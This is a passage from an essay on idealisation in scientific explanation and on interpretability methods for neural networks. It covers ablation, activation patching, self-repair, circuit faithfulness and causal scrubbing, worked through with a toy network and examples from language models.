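The tolerance is the largest error someone will accept. "B has no effect" passes at a tolerance of 0.1 and fails at 0.05. The range of inputs and conditions, which is part of the phenomenon, matters as much. If B could be as high as 20, it would add 2 to the output, and a run with x = 0 could give the same output as one with x = 1. Fleisher explains that LIME has the same limitation. A feature that LIME gives zero weight is unimportant only for small changes to the input, and a big enough change in that feature might reverse the decision.

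Small falsehoods can also add up. Suppose the network had thirty units like B, each adding or subtracting 0.1 at random and independently of the others. Ignoring any one of them would be harmless, but together they could shift the output by as much as 3. In about 2 per cent of the runs where x is 1, they would pull y below 1, closer to 0 than to 2. A circuit diagram typically ignores thousands of components, so one has to judge the omissions together.

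Sullivan's example of an idealisation that went wrong is a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. The institute later dropped the assumption because it placed a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. The assumption might have done little harm in a rough estimate of the country's total emissions. But people wanted to know how much of the pollution came from farms rather than roads, and the distance is a difference-maker for that question.

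### Models that distort real causes

Angela Potochnik, whose 2017 book *Idealization and the Aims of Science* Fleisher draws on, would reject the criterion because some good models deliberately distort difference-makers. Vampire bats, for example, must feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Biologists explain how natural selection could produce such generosity by modelling it as a repeated game in which a bat does best in the long run by sharing with those that share.

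The model assumes that the bats meet only in pairs, reproduce asexually and are infinite in number. The last two assumptions guarantee that a successful trait spreads exactly in proportion to its success. In a real colony, chance and the shuffling of genes also affect which traits spread. According to Fleisher, the model leaves these factors out because they do affect the outcome and would make the effect of sharing harder to see.

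The criterion can accommodate the bat model, but only if we specify the phenomenon carefully. The exact number of sharers in a particular colony depends on chance, and a model that excludes chance is wrong about that number. Biologists, however, asked why sharing could spread when selfishness looks more advantageous. If sharing has the advantage with or without chance, chance isn't a difference-maker for why sharing spreads rather than selfishness. If sharing spread in some colony purely by luck, though, the model would be an incorrect explanation of what happened there.

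Claude's addition suggests a similar case. A researcher studying how Claude finds the last digit of 36 + 59 could assume that the other path, which only estimates the size of the sum, always gets the tens digit right. This assumption is false, and the estimating path is a difference-maker for the answer as a whole. But the assumption is harmless when explaining why Claude said 95 and not 94, because both numbers have the same tens digit and the last-digit path determines which one Claude gives. It is an error when explaining why Claude said 95 and not 85, because the estimating path then makes the difference.

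The weakness of this reply to Potochnik is that anyone can rescue a false statement by changing the question afterwards. The criterion is therefore of very little use unless researchers state the phenomenon and the contrast before they test the explanation. Potochnik is also right that a falsehood can be useful, as in the bat model, where it makes the pattern visible. The criterion covers only when a falsehood is tolerable.

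Catherine Elgin goes further, and Doyle, Egan and colleagues class her as a "non-factivist", someone who thinks that even radical departures from the truth don't always prevent understanding. Her best-known example is the ideal gas, whose molecules are perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, yet students who learn the ideal gas law understand gases better. On this view, a circuit diagram that was false in most respects might still provide understanding if it made a real feature of the network stand out.

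An opponent can answer that the students understand a truth, which is that interactions between molecules hardly affect the pressure of a thin gas. The series of correction terms establishes this without assuming that the molecules don't interact. This seems right, although Sullivan thinks the false assumption makes it clear that the interactions are irrelevant, while a more accurate model hides this. Either way, the ideal gas satisfies the criterion for thin gases and fails it for dense ones, so it doesn't show that a falsehood about a difference-maker can be harmless.

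Another response is to deny that idealised statements are false. Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, observes that the ideal gas law is exactly true of gases made of non-interacting points, and treats such conditions as part of what the law claims. On this reading, explanation 1 would say that y = 2A when B is 0. That is true, but it describes no actual run, because B is always +1 or −1. A more useful reading is that y = 2A to within 0.1, which is explanation 1 with its tolerance stated.

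*Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models can't be divided into an accurate part that does the explaining and a distorted part that doesn't matter. Accounts like Strevens's assume that this division is possible. The toy network is unusually easy to divide because its output is a sum and each unit contributes its own share. In a network where components alter one another's effects, there may be no way to determine how much each contributes to the output. We can still apply the criterion to a whole set of false statements, but if the set fails, we can't use the criterion to tell which statements are responsible.

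### True information from a false model

Neuroscientists often assume that a neuron's long fibre is a perfect cylinder and that the ions around it are evenly spread. Craver says that such models convey true information about what produces the neuron's signal, but do not represent it truly. He adds that calling a model idealised implies that there is something for it to be false about, so he would contrast how-possibly models with models that describe the actual mechanism "within the limits of idealization".

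Craver's distinction between idealised models and "entirely false" ones is helpful, but it leaves the limits unclear. It doesn't exclude Explanation 2, which also conveys some true information, such as that y is close to twice the value of C. We can exclude Explanation 2 only if we require the information to be about what makes a difference to the phenomenon, and to judge that we need to know what the phenomenon is being contrasted with.

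Craver and David Kaplan's 2011 mapping requirement is more definite. Under it, a model's variables and dependencies must match the parts and causal relations of the mechanism. This permits abstraction, so a model can leave B out. Read strictly, it rules out the idealisation that B is present but has no effect, because the real dependency is 0.1. The requirement therefore needs some tolerance, which is easy to add.

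Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, argues that the requirement is too strong for another reason. An explanation can say what a mechanism is not like without mapping any variable onto any part. He proposes instead that a model explains a phenomenon when it gives approximately true information about whatever the phenomenon depends on, which lets people work out how the phenomenon would have differed under other conditions.

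The value of such negative information depends on how many possibilities are left. In the toy network, learning that neither B nor C carries x to the output shows that A does. Learning that Claude doesn't carry the 1 rules out one method of addition but leaves many others.

### Sullivan's framework

Sullivan designed SIDEs ("separating idealization from deceptive explanations") for people who build or use methods like LIME. With it, they can examine, in stages, what the explanation is for, what practice of idealisation the method belongs to and what justifies that practice, what ideals and rules govern it, and whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. An idealisation succeeds if it meets the standard at every stage and the stages fit together.

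The question about purpose comes first because a falsehood that is harmless for one purpose can matter for another. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. The applicant may want to know why the model rejected it, or what to do to get a loan next time. If the biggest factor was the applicant's gender, an explanation of the decision has to mention it, but practical advice can leave it out. Advice also has to be right about the world as well as the model. If the model treats income and debt as independent, an explanation of the model can do the same, but advice has to allow for the fact that a change in one may well alter the other in the applicant's life. Sullivan concludes that an explanation meant as advice must make clear that it is not an account of the model's reasons.

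Philosophers of physics have seldom had to ask her question about the audience. The ideal gas law rarely misleads physicists, because they know which of its assumptions are false and when that matters. Someone who receives an explanation from an AI system often knows neither. Similarly, "y = 2A" can mislead a reader who has never heard of B and uses the equation to work out whether y is positive when x is 0.

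For the stage that deals with rules, Sullivan turns Strevens's test into conditions that someone could check. Let b be the original model and e the explanation. The *map* rule requires the same output for every input:

b(x) = e(x) for every x.

The *elimination* rule starts from the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Call this set I, and let X be all the features. Removing any selection Y from I must leave the original model's decision unchanged:

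b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y within I.

Sullivan means the rules for a model's input features, but they work equally well on the units of the toy network. Here the decision is whether y is greater than 1. Both explanations satisfy the map rule, because both give the right decision on all four kinds of run. Explanation 1 also satisfies the elimination rule, because it treats B and C as irrelevant and removing either or both never changes the decision. Explanation 2 treats A and B as irrelevant, but when x is 1, removing A leaves y at 0.1 or −0.1, which reverses the decision, so explanation 2 fails the elimination rule.

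An explanation that treats every unit as relevant passes the elimination rule automatically, because it has nothing in I to remove. The rule therefore also needs to require that an explanation keep as few features as possible, as Strevens's account does.

A third rule, *prob*, relaxes either of the others by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold t. Sullivan thinks this may be acceptable for finding faults in a model, but not for telling someone the actual reason for a decision. She suggests that even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low, but doesn't say what would be high enough. She also leaves open whether difference-making should be causal, probabilistic or of some other kind, and whether AI explanations need a new practice of idealisation with its own justification.

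Sullivan concludes that failure is widespread among the leading methods. This conclusion is not firmly settled, because it rests on a qualitative review and on the working assumption that these methods aim at minimalist idealisation. In one comparison she reports, the best method agreed with the original model about 85 per cent of the time, which breaks the map rule. Her evidence on the elimination rule was only indirect, such as an experiment in which researchers built models that led LIME to hide the feature that mattered most. She knew of no experiment that tested the rule directly by removing the supposedly irrelevant features and checking whether the model's decision stayed the same.

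## What ablation and activation patching can show

Sullivan's elimination rule calls for removing whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and checking the model's decision. Researchers who study networks' internals routinely run such tests, using ablation and activation patching.

Researchers use ablation to find out whether a behaviour needs a particular part of the network on the inputs they are testing. In the toy network, where y = 2A + 0.1B + 0C, setting A to 0 lowers y by 2 when x is 1 and has no effect when x is 0, because A is already 0. Setting A to its average value, 0.5, lowers y by 1 when x is 1 and raises it by 1 when x is 0. So even for a unit whose role we know exactly, the measured effect depends on the input and the replacement value.

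Setting C to any value leaves y unchanged. Explanation 2, y = 2C, predicts that setting C to 0 when x is 1 will lower y by 2, so this one test refutes it. Ordinary runs could not refute it, no matter how many were done.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Ablation is less precise in a language model, because one activation can carry several pieces of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations reflect that the prompt is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location. An ablation that disrupted any of this information could make the answer wrong. With activation patching, a researcher can choose which piece of information to change. Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but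 keeps the language, while copying them from an Italian version of the prompt changes only the language.

Activation patching copies activations between a clean run, in which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted run, in which the input has been altered. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") shows whether the behaviour breaks without the clean value.

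In the toy network, x = 1 in the clean run and x = 0 in the corrupted run. Copying A = 1 into the corrupted run raises y from near 0 to near 2, and copying A = 0 into the clean run lowers it from near 2 to near 0. Copying C in either direction does not change y.

The two directions agree here, but they often don't. Suppose the network does have a unit D that also copies x. Either unit is enough if the output is y = 2 max(A, D) + 0.1B, but both are needed if it is y = 2 min(A, D) + 0.1B. The table gives the change in y.

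| Intervention | Either unit is enough (max) | Both units are needed (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 when x = 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Set A and D to 0 when x = 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Set A to 1 when x = 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Set A and D to 1 when x = 0 | +2 | +2 |

If we only tried to break the behaviour, one unit at a time, we would conclude that the first network uses neither A nor D. We would conclude the same about the second network if we only tried to restore the behaviour one unit at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first case an OR gate and the second an AND gate, and say that both occur in real transformers. Redundant heads behave like an OR gate, and an attention head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate.

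Even when patching a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, the component may also depend on earlier parts of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words restores "Prize", but the neuron can't recognise the phrase on its own, since its clean activation already includes the effect of the head. Noising, which copies corrupted activations into a clean run, identifies the neuron, the head and both words.

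Patching a part normally affects every later part that reads from it. In path patching, a researcher changes only what one later part receives, to test whether the effect travels along that connection. This adds nothing in the toy network, because A has only one outgoing connection. But it can distinguish between two networks in which a unit E copies A, one with y = 2E and the other with y = A + E. Copying A = 1 into a run with x = 0 raises y by 2 in both. If we patch only the direct connection from A to the output, y doesn't change in the first network but rises by 1 in the second. A diagram with no line from A to the output would therefore be correct only for the first network.

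A patching result is always about the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching will find parts that distinguish the two politicians. It won't find parts that register that the answer should be a country, because those parts do the same thing in both runs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. The study uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes the letter of the right answer and one that changes its content. Testing an explanation with only one kind gives evidence for only one phenomenon.

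### Measuring the effect

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If r is the right answer to the clean prompt and r′ is the right answer to the corrupted one, the logit difference is

LD = logit(r) − logit(r′).

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compare this with other measures. They normalise the effect of a patch as

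effect = (LD in the patched run − LD in the corrupted run) / (LD in the clean run − LD in the corrupted run).

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. A part that works against the right answer gets a negative score.

We can use y in place of LD in the toy network. Suppose B is +1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, so y is 2.1 in the clean run and −0.1 in the corrupted run. Copying A's clean value into the corrupted run raises y to 1.9, so A scores 2/2.2, or about 0.91. B scores 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09, and C scores 0. These scores add up to 1 because y is a sum. In the network where either A or D is enough, A and D would each score 0.91, so the scores can't be read as shares of the credit.

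The main alternatives are the change in the probability of r and the change in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P is the clean run's probabilities and Q another run's, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)],

where the sum is over all tokens t. The effect of a patch is the amount by which it reduces this divergence. KL divergence takes in the whole output, including changes that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question.

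Probability has a different weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities also can't fall below zero, so a harmful part can lower the right answer's probability only slightly if that probability is already low. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, when it had to finish sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". After they altered the prompt, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant lowering the probability by at least 0.027. One head that earlier work had identified as harmful lowered it by 0.022, so they would have missed it if they hadn't also used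 the logit difference.

*Towards Best Practices* recommends the logit difference over probability, and Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) instead scores attention heads by how much a patch raises the probability of the expected word. That is a reasonable way to find heads that promote the answer, but a low score is weak evidence that a head has no effect.

The logit difference can mislead too. Suppose it is +6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either answer. The difference is then 0 and the normalised effect is 0.5, as if the patch had restored half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking each answer's score.

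### What to put in a part's place

Zero ablation replaces a component's value with 0, mean ablation replaces it with its average, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input chosen at random. Zero is the simplest choice but usually the hardest to justify, because there is no inherent reason for an activation of 0 to mean "no information". *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a circuit had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

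The choice of replacement value matters because replacing a part's value can harm the output in two ways, as Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It deletes information about the input, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of that loss. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

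"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" proposes using the constant a* that does the least damage on average over the inputs being studied. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. Any extra damage from another such replacement must therefore come from spoofing, which means giving the rest of the model misleading information about the input, because a* contains no more information about the particular input than the other replacement.

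The toy network shows the difference. The table gives the average squared change in y when we replace A, where x is 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half.

| Replacement for A | Original network | Either A or D is enough (max) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 0 |
| Average (0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value from a random input | 2 | 1 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0 |

In the second network, D can do everything that A does, so the network doesn't need A. Mean ablation still gives an effect of 0.5, all of it from spoofing. When x is 0, the ablation sets A to 0.5 and raises y to about 1, an output the network never normally gives. Zero ablation happens to be harmless here because A is already 0 when x is 0.

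Spoofing appears to account for much of the measured effect of ablation in real models. Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the same sentence-completion task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11 per cent of the loss from zero ablation, 18 per cent of that from resampling and 33 per cent of that from mean ablation. The rankings of components also differed between methods, so the choice of method can affect which components are included in a circuit.

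Optimal ablation also has a limitation, because the best constant depends on how common each input is. Suppose x is 1 on 90 per cent of runs of the original toy network. The best constant for A is then 0.9, and the average squared change in y is only 0.36, compared with 3.6 for zero ablation, even though A's function in the network has not changed. Optimal ablation measures how much A helps the network distinguish its inputs, which is less when nearly all of them are the same. Setting A to 0 is a more informative way to test whether an output near 2 depends on A being 1.

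Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual methods on a single scale. They pair each input with a partner that has the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint of a part's values on the two inputs, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original input, then setting the part to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

At λ = 1 the part has its normal value, at 0 its value does not indicate which input is present, and at −1 it has its partner's value. For unit A, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on both inputs. Zero ablation gives a dose of −1 when x is 1, which changes y by 2, and a dose of 1 when x is 0, which leaves y unchanged. In a language model the dose varies between pairs. When a part's values on the two inputs are close, Δ is small, so even a modest change can be a very large dose. An average over many prompts therefore mixes interventions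 of quite different strengths.

### Parts that matter but seem not to

Redundancy makes ablation miss parts that matter, such as A and D in the network where either is enough. A defender of explanation 2 of the original network could therefore argue that C does carry x, and that another unit takes over when C is missing. Ablating C by itself can't rule this out, but setting A to 0 and leaving C intact can. When x is 1, y then falls to near 0, which means C can't be carrying x to the output.

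A backup can also be inactive until the component it backs up fails. Suppose D = max(0, x − A) and y = 2(A + D) + 0.1B. On ordinary runs A equals x, so D is 0. If we set A to 0 when x is 1, D becomes 1 and y stays near 2. The *total effect* of removing A, when the rest of the network can respond, is zero. The *direct effect*, when D is held at its ordinary value of 0, is a fall of 2 in y.

When part of a network is removed, later parts can compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers removed one layer at a time and tracked how much later layers contributed to the logit of the model's highest-scoring answer. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lowered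 the answer's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which others had suggested was the reason models learn self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in several models and used ordinary text from the kind of data the models had trained on. They define

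self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so removing the head raised the right answer's logit. They rejected the idea that later heads are generally repaired by a uniform 70 per cent.

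Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before producing logits, a transformer divides its final activations by a number that reflects their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the scaling raises what remains by 2 per cent. The logit falls to 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling contributes around 30 per cent, but they warn against treating the figure as precise. They describe it sometimes as a share of self-repair and sometimes as a share of a head's direct effect.

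Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head adds. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That was the head's net contribution to the output, so it isn't obvious that ablation has underestimated the head. But it would be wrong to conclude from the small effect that the head does little or that the neurons do nothing.

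Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that cancellation of this kind explains it. They gave four language models true and false statements to judge, identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict, and varied the size of an intervention on those neurons. Of 81 later parts that the neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and their contributions followed a roughly straight line as the intervention grew or shrank. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have produced a bend in the line. Most of these parts opposed the main neurons' signal, even on runs without the intervention. The evidence doesn't yet overturn Rushing and Nanda's conclusion about ordinary text, because it covers one type of question and parts chosen for their link to words about truth, along with a smaller test on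 GPT-2 small.

Removing several parts together can reveal backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, yet these make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by removing heads already known to be important, then looking for heads whose importance grows. It tested this method on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model ranked a backup above a randomly chosen other head about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With three main heads already removed, the figure was 94 per cent. The method needs a good list of main heads to start from, so it is better for completing a partly known circuit than for finding a new one.

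Self-repair is a bigger problem for measuring how much a part contributes than for deciding whether it belongs in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still rank near the top even when self-repair greatly reduces their measured effects. Researchers are most likely to misclassify borderline parts.

### Parts that seem to matter but don't

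An intervention can also give an idle part an effect that it never has on ordinary runs. Suppose we add the term 10 max(0, C − 1) to the toy network's output. On ordinary runs C is never greater than 1, so the term is always 0 and C does nothing. If a researcher adds noise that happens to raise C to 3, y jumps by 20 and C looks ten times as important as A. The measurement correctly shows what would happen if C were 3, but it is irrelevant to explaining how the network behaves when nobody intervenes.

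Zhang and Nanda found signs of this problem when they compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the model's representation of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They used both to look for the layers of a larger GPT-2 model that store facts. Peak effects were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Earlier researchers had taken a clear peak in the middle layers as evidence of where the model stores facts, but that peak was much less noticeable with replacement.

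The difference between the results from noise and replacement doesn't by itself show which method is right, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peaks. The evidence against noise comes from the attention heads in GPT-2 small during the sentence-completion task. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave 58 per cent of their attention to the correct name. Replacing a name changed which name they attended to but left the pattern intact. With noise, they gave 26 per cent of their attention to one name and 21 per cent to the other. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they tested only models with up to 6 billion parameters, but it is enough to make replacement the better default.

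The choice of which words to replace also affects which parts activation patching finds. Changing the repeated name in the sentence missed most of the three attention heads that copy the answer, but almost every method found all three when the other names were changed instead. Both sets of prompts were ordinary English, so avoiding unusual activations does not guarantee a complete list of parts.

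More recent work measures how unusual the activations become after an intervention. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied where the model Gemma 3 represents its confidence in an answer. It compared how far each intervention moved the activations with their natural variation across 3,000 trials, and repeated the interventions at the next token position as a control. The activations moved about as far at both positions, but the effects on the model's stated confidence were very different, a pattern that general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses the harder problem of telling harmful departures from normal activations apart from harmless ones. It cites evidence that such departures are common across patching methods, so finding one is not enough reason to discard a result.

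Software and theory texts have started to include warnings about these methods. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, labels zero ablation as outside the normal range by design. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends patching unrelated parts as a control and repeating the tests on new prompts. If patching an unrelated part has the same effect, the original result is little evidence about the part named in the explanation.

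### Three criteria for a circuit

The tests so far involve one or two parts, but a proposed circuit is a claim about a whole set of parts. Researchers usually judge it by three criteria, which Kevin Wang and colleagues used in 2022 for the circuit behind the sentence-completion task. Let M be the whole network, S the circuit, and F a score for how well a set of parts performs the behaviour when everything outside the set is ablated.

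- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs about as well as the whole network, so F(S) ≈ F(M). This is behavioural faithfulness applied to a circuit.
- *Completeness*: for every group of parts K within the circuit, removing K has about the same result in the circuit as in the whole network, so F(S without K) ≈ F(M without K).
- *Minimality*: for every part v in the circuit, there is some group K of its other parts such that once K is gone, removing v as well clearly changes F.

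The network in which either A or D is enough shows why the reference to K is needed. Let F be the difference between y at x = 1 and y at x = 0, which is 2 for the whole network, and use zero ablation. A circuit containing only A also scores 2, so it is perfectly faithful. It isn't complete, because removing A reduces the circuit's score to 0, while the whole network without A still scores 2 because it contains D.

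The circuit containing both A and D is complete. It is also minimal because removing A matters once D is gone, even though removing A alone changes nothing. If we add C, the circuit stays faithful and complete but is no longer minimal, since removing C never makes a difference. We can therefore detect an omitted backup by testing completeness and an idle part by testing minimality, but testing faithfulness detects neither.

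Completeness is hard to check because K can be any group of parts. A circuit with 30 parts has more than a billion such groups, so researchers can test only a selection. Heimersheim and Nanda say that circuit studies typically don't claim minimality, meaning that they have found the smallest set of parts. They suggest comparing circuits by how much performance they recover for their size. By that standard, recovering 80 per cent of the performance with 1 per cent of the parts is more impressive than recovering 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

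Faithfulness is harder to judge when some parts of the network work against the behaviour. A circuit that leaves them out can perform better than the whole network, and one that also leaves out some helpful parts can match the network's performance exactly, because the two errors cancel. KL divergence helps because it penalises departures in either direction, but Heimersheim and Nanda regard the problem as unsolved.

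All three criteria also depend on the ablation method, so a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher reports what replaced the missing parts. If we set D to its average of 0.5 instead of 0, the circuit containing only A gives a y of about 2 when x is 1 and about 1 when x is 0. Its score is then 1, which makes it only 50 per cent faithful. Li and Janson found a similar dependence in the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand for the sentence-completion task. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 per cent lower than the hand-found circuit. With other methods, a computer search found smaller circuits whose losses were 84 to 85 per cent lower, which would make the hand-found circuit look very poor.

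A circuit can meet all three criteria even if the explanation of what its parts do is false. The mistaken explanation, that A itself does the doubling, involves the same unit as the correct one. Ablating the units outside the circuit therefore gives the same scores for both, because the scores depend only on which parts the circuit contains. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to work out from each one what value A should have and what should happen to y when A takes a different value.

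## Testing a whole account at once

In the toy network, where y = 2A + 0.1B + 0C, a reader can easily see that A doesn't do the doubling, because A is 1 when x is 1. A language model's activations are much harder to interpret, because nobody knows in advance what a value such as 0.37 represents.

Suppose someone claims that a particular part of Claude computes the last digit of 36 + 59. If removing that part stops the model from answering 95, the part matters for this sum, but it might compute the whole sum or only detect that the second number ends in 9. The claim also predicts what should happen if researchers replace the part's activation with its activation from another sum. If they use 41 + 34, whose answer also ends in 5, the model should still answer 95. If they use 41 + 33, whose answer ends in 4, the model should answer 94, the nearest number to 92 with that last digit.

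Swaps like these test what a part computes, but making them one part at a time can make an explanation look more accurate than it is. All the other parts still carry information about the original sum, and they may make up for what the explanation gets wrong.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a way to simultaneously make all the swaps an explanation allows. The researcher first states the explanation as a graph, where nodes are steps in a calculation and lines show which steps feed into others, and also states which part of the network carries out each step. Any part the explanation doesn't mention counts as irrelevant to the behaviour.

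For example, suppose a network takes three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part P checks the first number, part Q checks the second, and part R combines the results. Another part, S, also feeds into R, but the hypothesis treats S and the third number as irrelevant. A test on the input (5, 6, 7) could go like this:

1. The right answer for (5, 6, 7) is "yes". By the hypothesis, R's activation could come from any input with the same answer, so the researcher picks one at random, such as (1, 9, 2).
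2. In (1, 9, 2), the first number fails the check and the second passes. P's activation can therefore come from any input whose first number fails, such as (2, 8, 8), and Q's from any input whose second number passes, such as (0, 7, 5).
3. S's activation can come from any input at all, such as (6, 1, 4).
4. The researcher computes R from these three activations, lets the network finish, and scores its output against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

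The same rule applies to what P and Q receive, so P keeps the first number, 2, but gets its other two numbers from a random input. By the end, almost nothing of (5, 6, 7) remains, but if the hypothesis is right, the network will still answer "yes". If R also uses the third number, or if P responds to the size of the first number, the network will often give the wrong answer. The researcher repeats the test with many random choices and averages the results.

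In the toy network, under explanation 1, a researcher can take A from any run with the same x, and B and C from any run. These swaps change y by at most 0.2. Under explanation 2, A can also come from any run. When x is 1, about half of these swaps set A to 0 and y falls to near 0, so explanation 2 fails. But causal scrubbing can't detect that the claim that A does the doubling is false. Two runs have the same value of 2x exactly when they have the same value of x, so "A holds x" and "A holds 2x" allow the same swaps.

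### The bracket model

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, at every point when reading from right to left, as this model seems to, the opening brackets don't outnumber the closing ones. The string "(())" is balanced, while "())(" has equal numbers but fails the second check.

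The researchers had already studied the model by hand. Their first hypothesis was that two attention heads compare the total numbers of brackets and a third head makes the running check. They measured how much of the model's performance survived scrubbing with the formula

recovered = 1 − (L(scrubbed) − L(original)) / (L(shuffled) − L(original)).

Here L is the loss, a penalty that is largest when the model is confident and wrong. L(shuffled) is the loss after randomly shuffling the right answers among the strings.

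The first hypothesis recovered 88 per cent. When the researchers added that the two counting heads also check whether the string begins with an opening bracket, the figure rose to 93 per cent. Nothing about the first figure had shown that this check was missing. A string that begins with a closing bracket can never be balanced, so the check is closely related to those already in the hypothesis, and omitting it lowered the figure only moderately.

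The hypothesis did worse when it was more detailed. It recovered 88 per cent when it included an account of where the counting heads get their information, 84 per cent when it instead included an account of how the third head makes the running check, and 72 per cent when it included both. More specific claims allow more swaps, so small errors build up. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways, either because it missed some routes through the model or because it didn't describe the features quite correctly.

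It is hard to say whether 72 per cent is good. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. Only 26 per cent of the test strings were balanced, and a program that ignored the brackets and gave every string a 26 per cent chance of being balanced would have had a lower loss, about 0.57. The comparison is rather harsh, because the model is nearly always confident and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. But it does show that the score isn't the percentage of the explanation that is correct.

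A member of the team later regretted thinking they knew how to interpret these scores. They suggested testing whether an explanation helps with some further task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. They also came to think that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation that a person can understand for any model beyond toy size. That is one researcher's judgement, and it depends on how faithful an explanation has to be.

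A high score can also be misleading, because the score depends on how much the hypothesis claims. The hypothesis "the whole network works out whether the string is balanced" scores 100 per cent, since it allows only swaps of the final output between strings with the same answer. A hypothesis can even score higher for a bad reason when it is made more specific. When the researchers split the input to the third head into several pieces and drew each from a different string, the score rose from 77 to 84 per cent. They thought mixing the pieces had diluted evidence that the hypothesis failed to account for.

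Redwood Research proposed letting an opponent add detail to vague hypotheses wherever it would change the score most. This method still cannot test some claims. If a hypothesis allows swaps only between inputs with a certain property, and only one input in the data has it, no swap is possible.

### Causal abstraction

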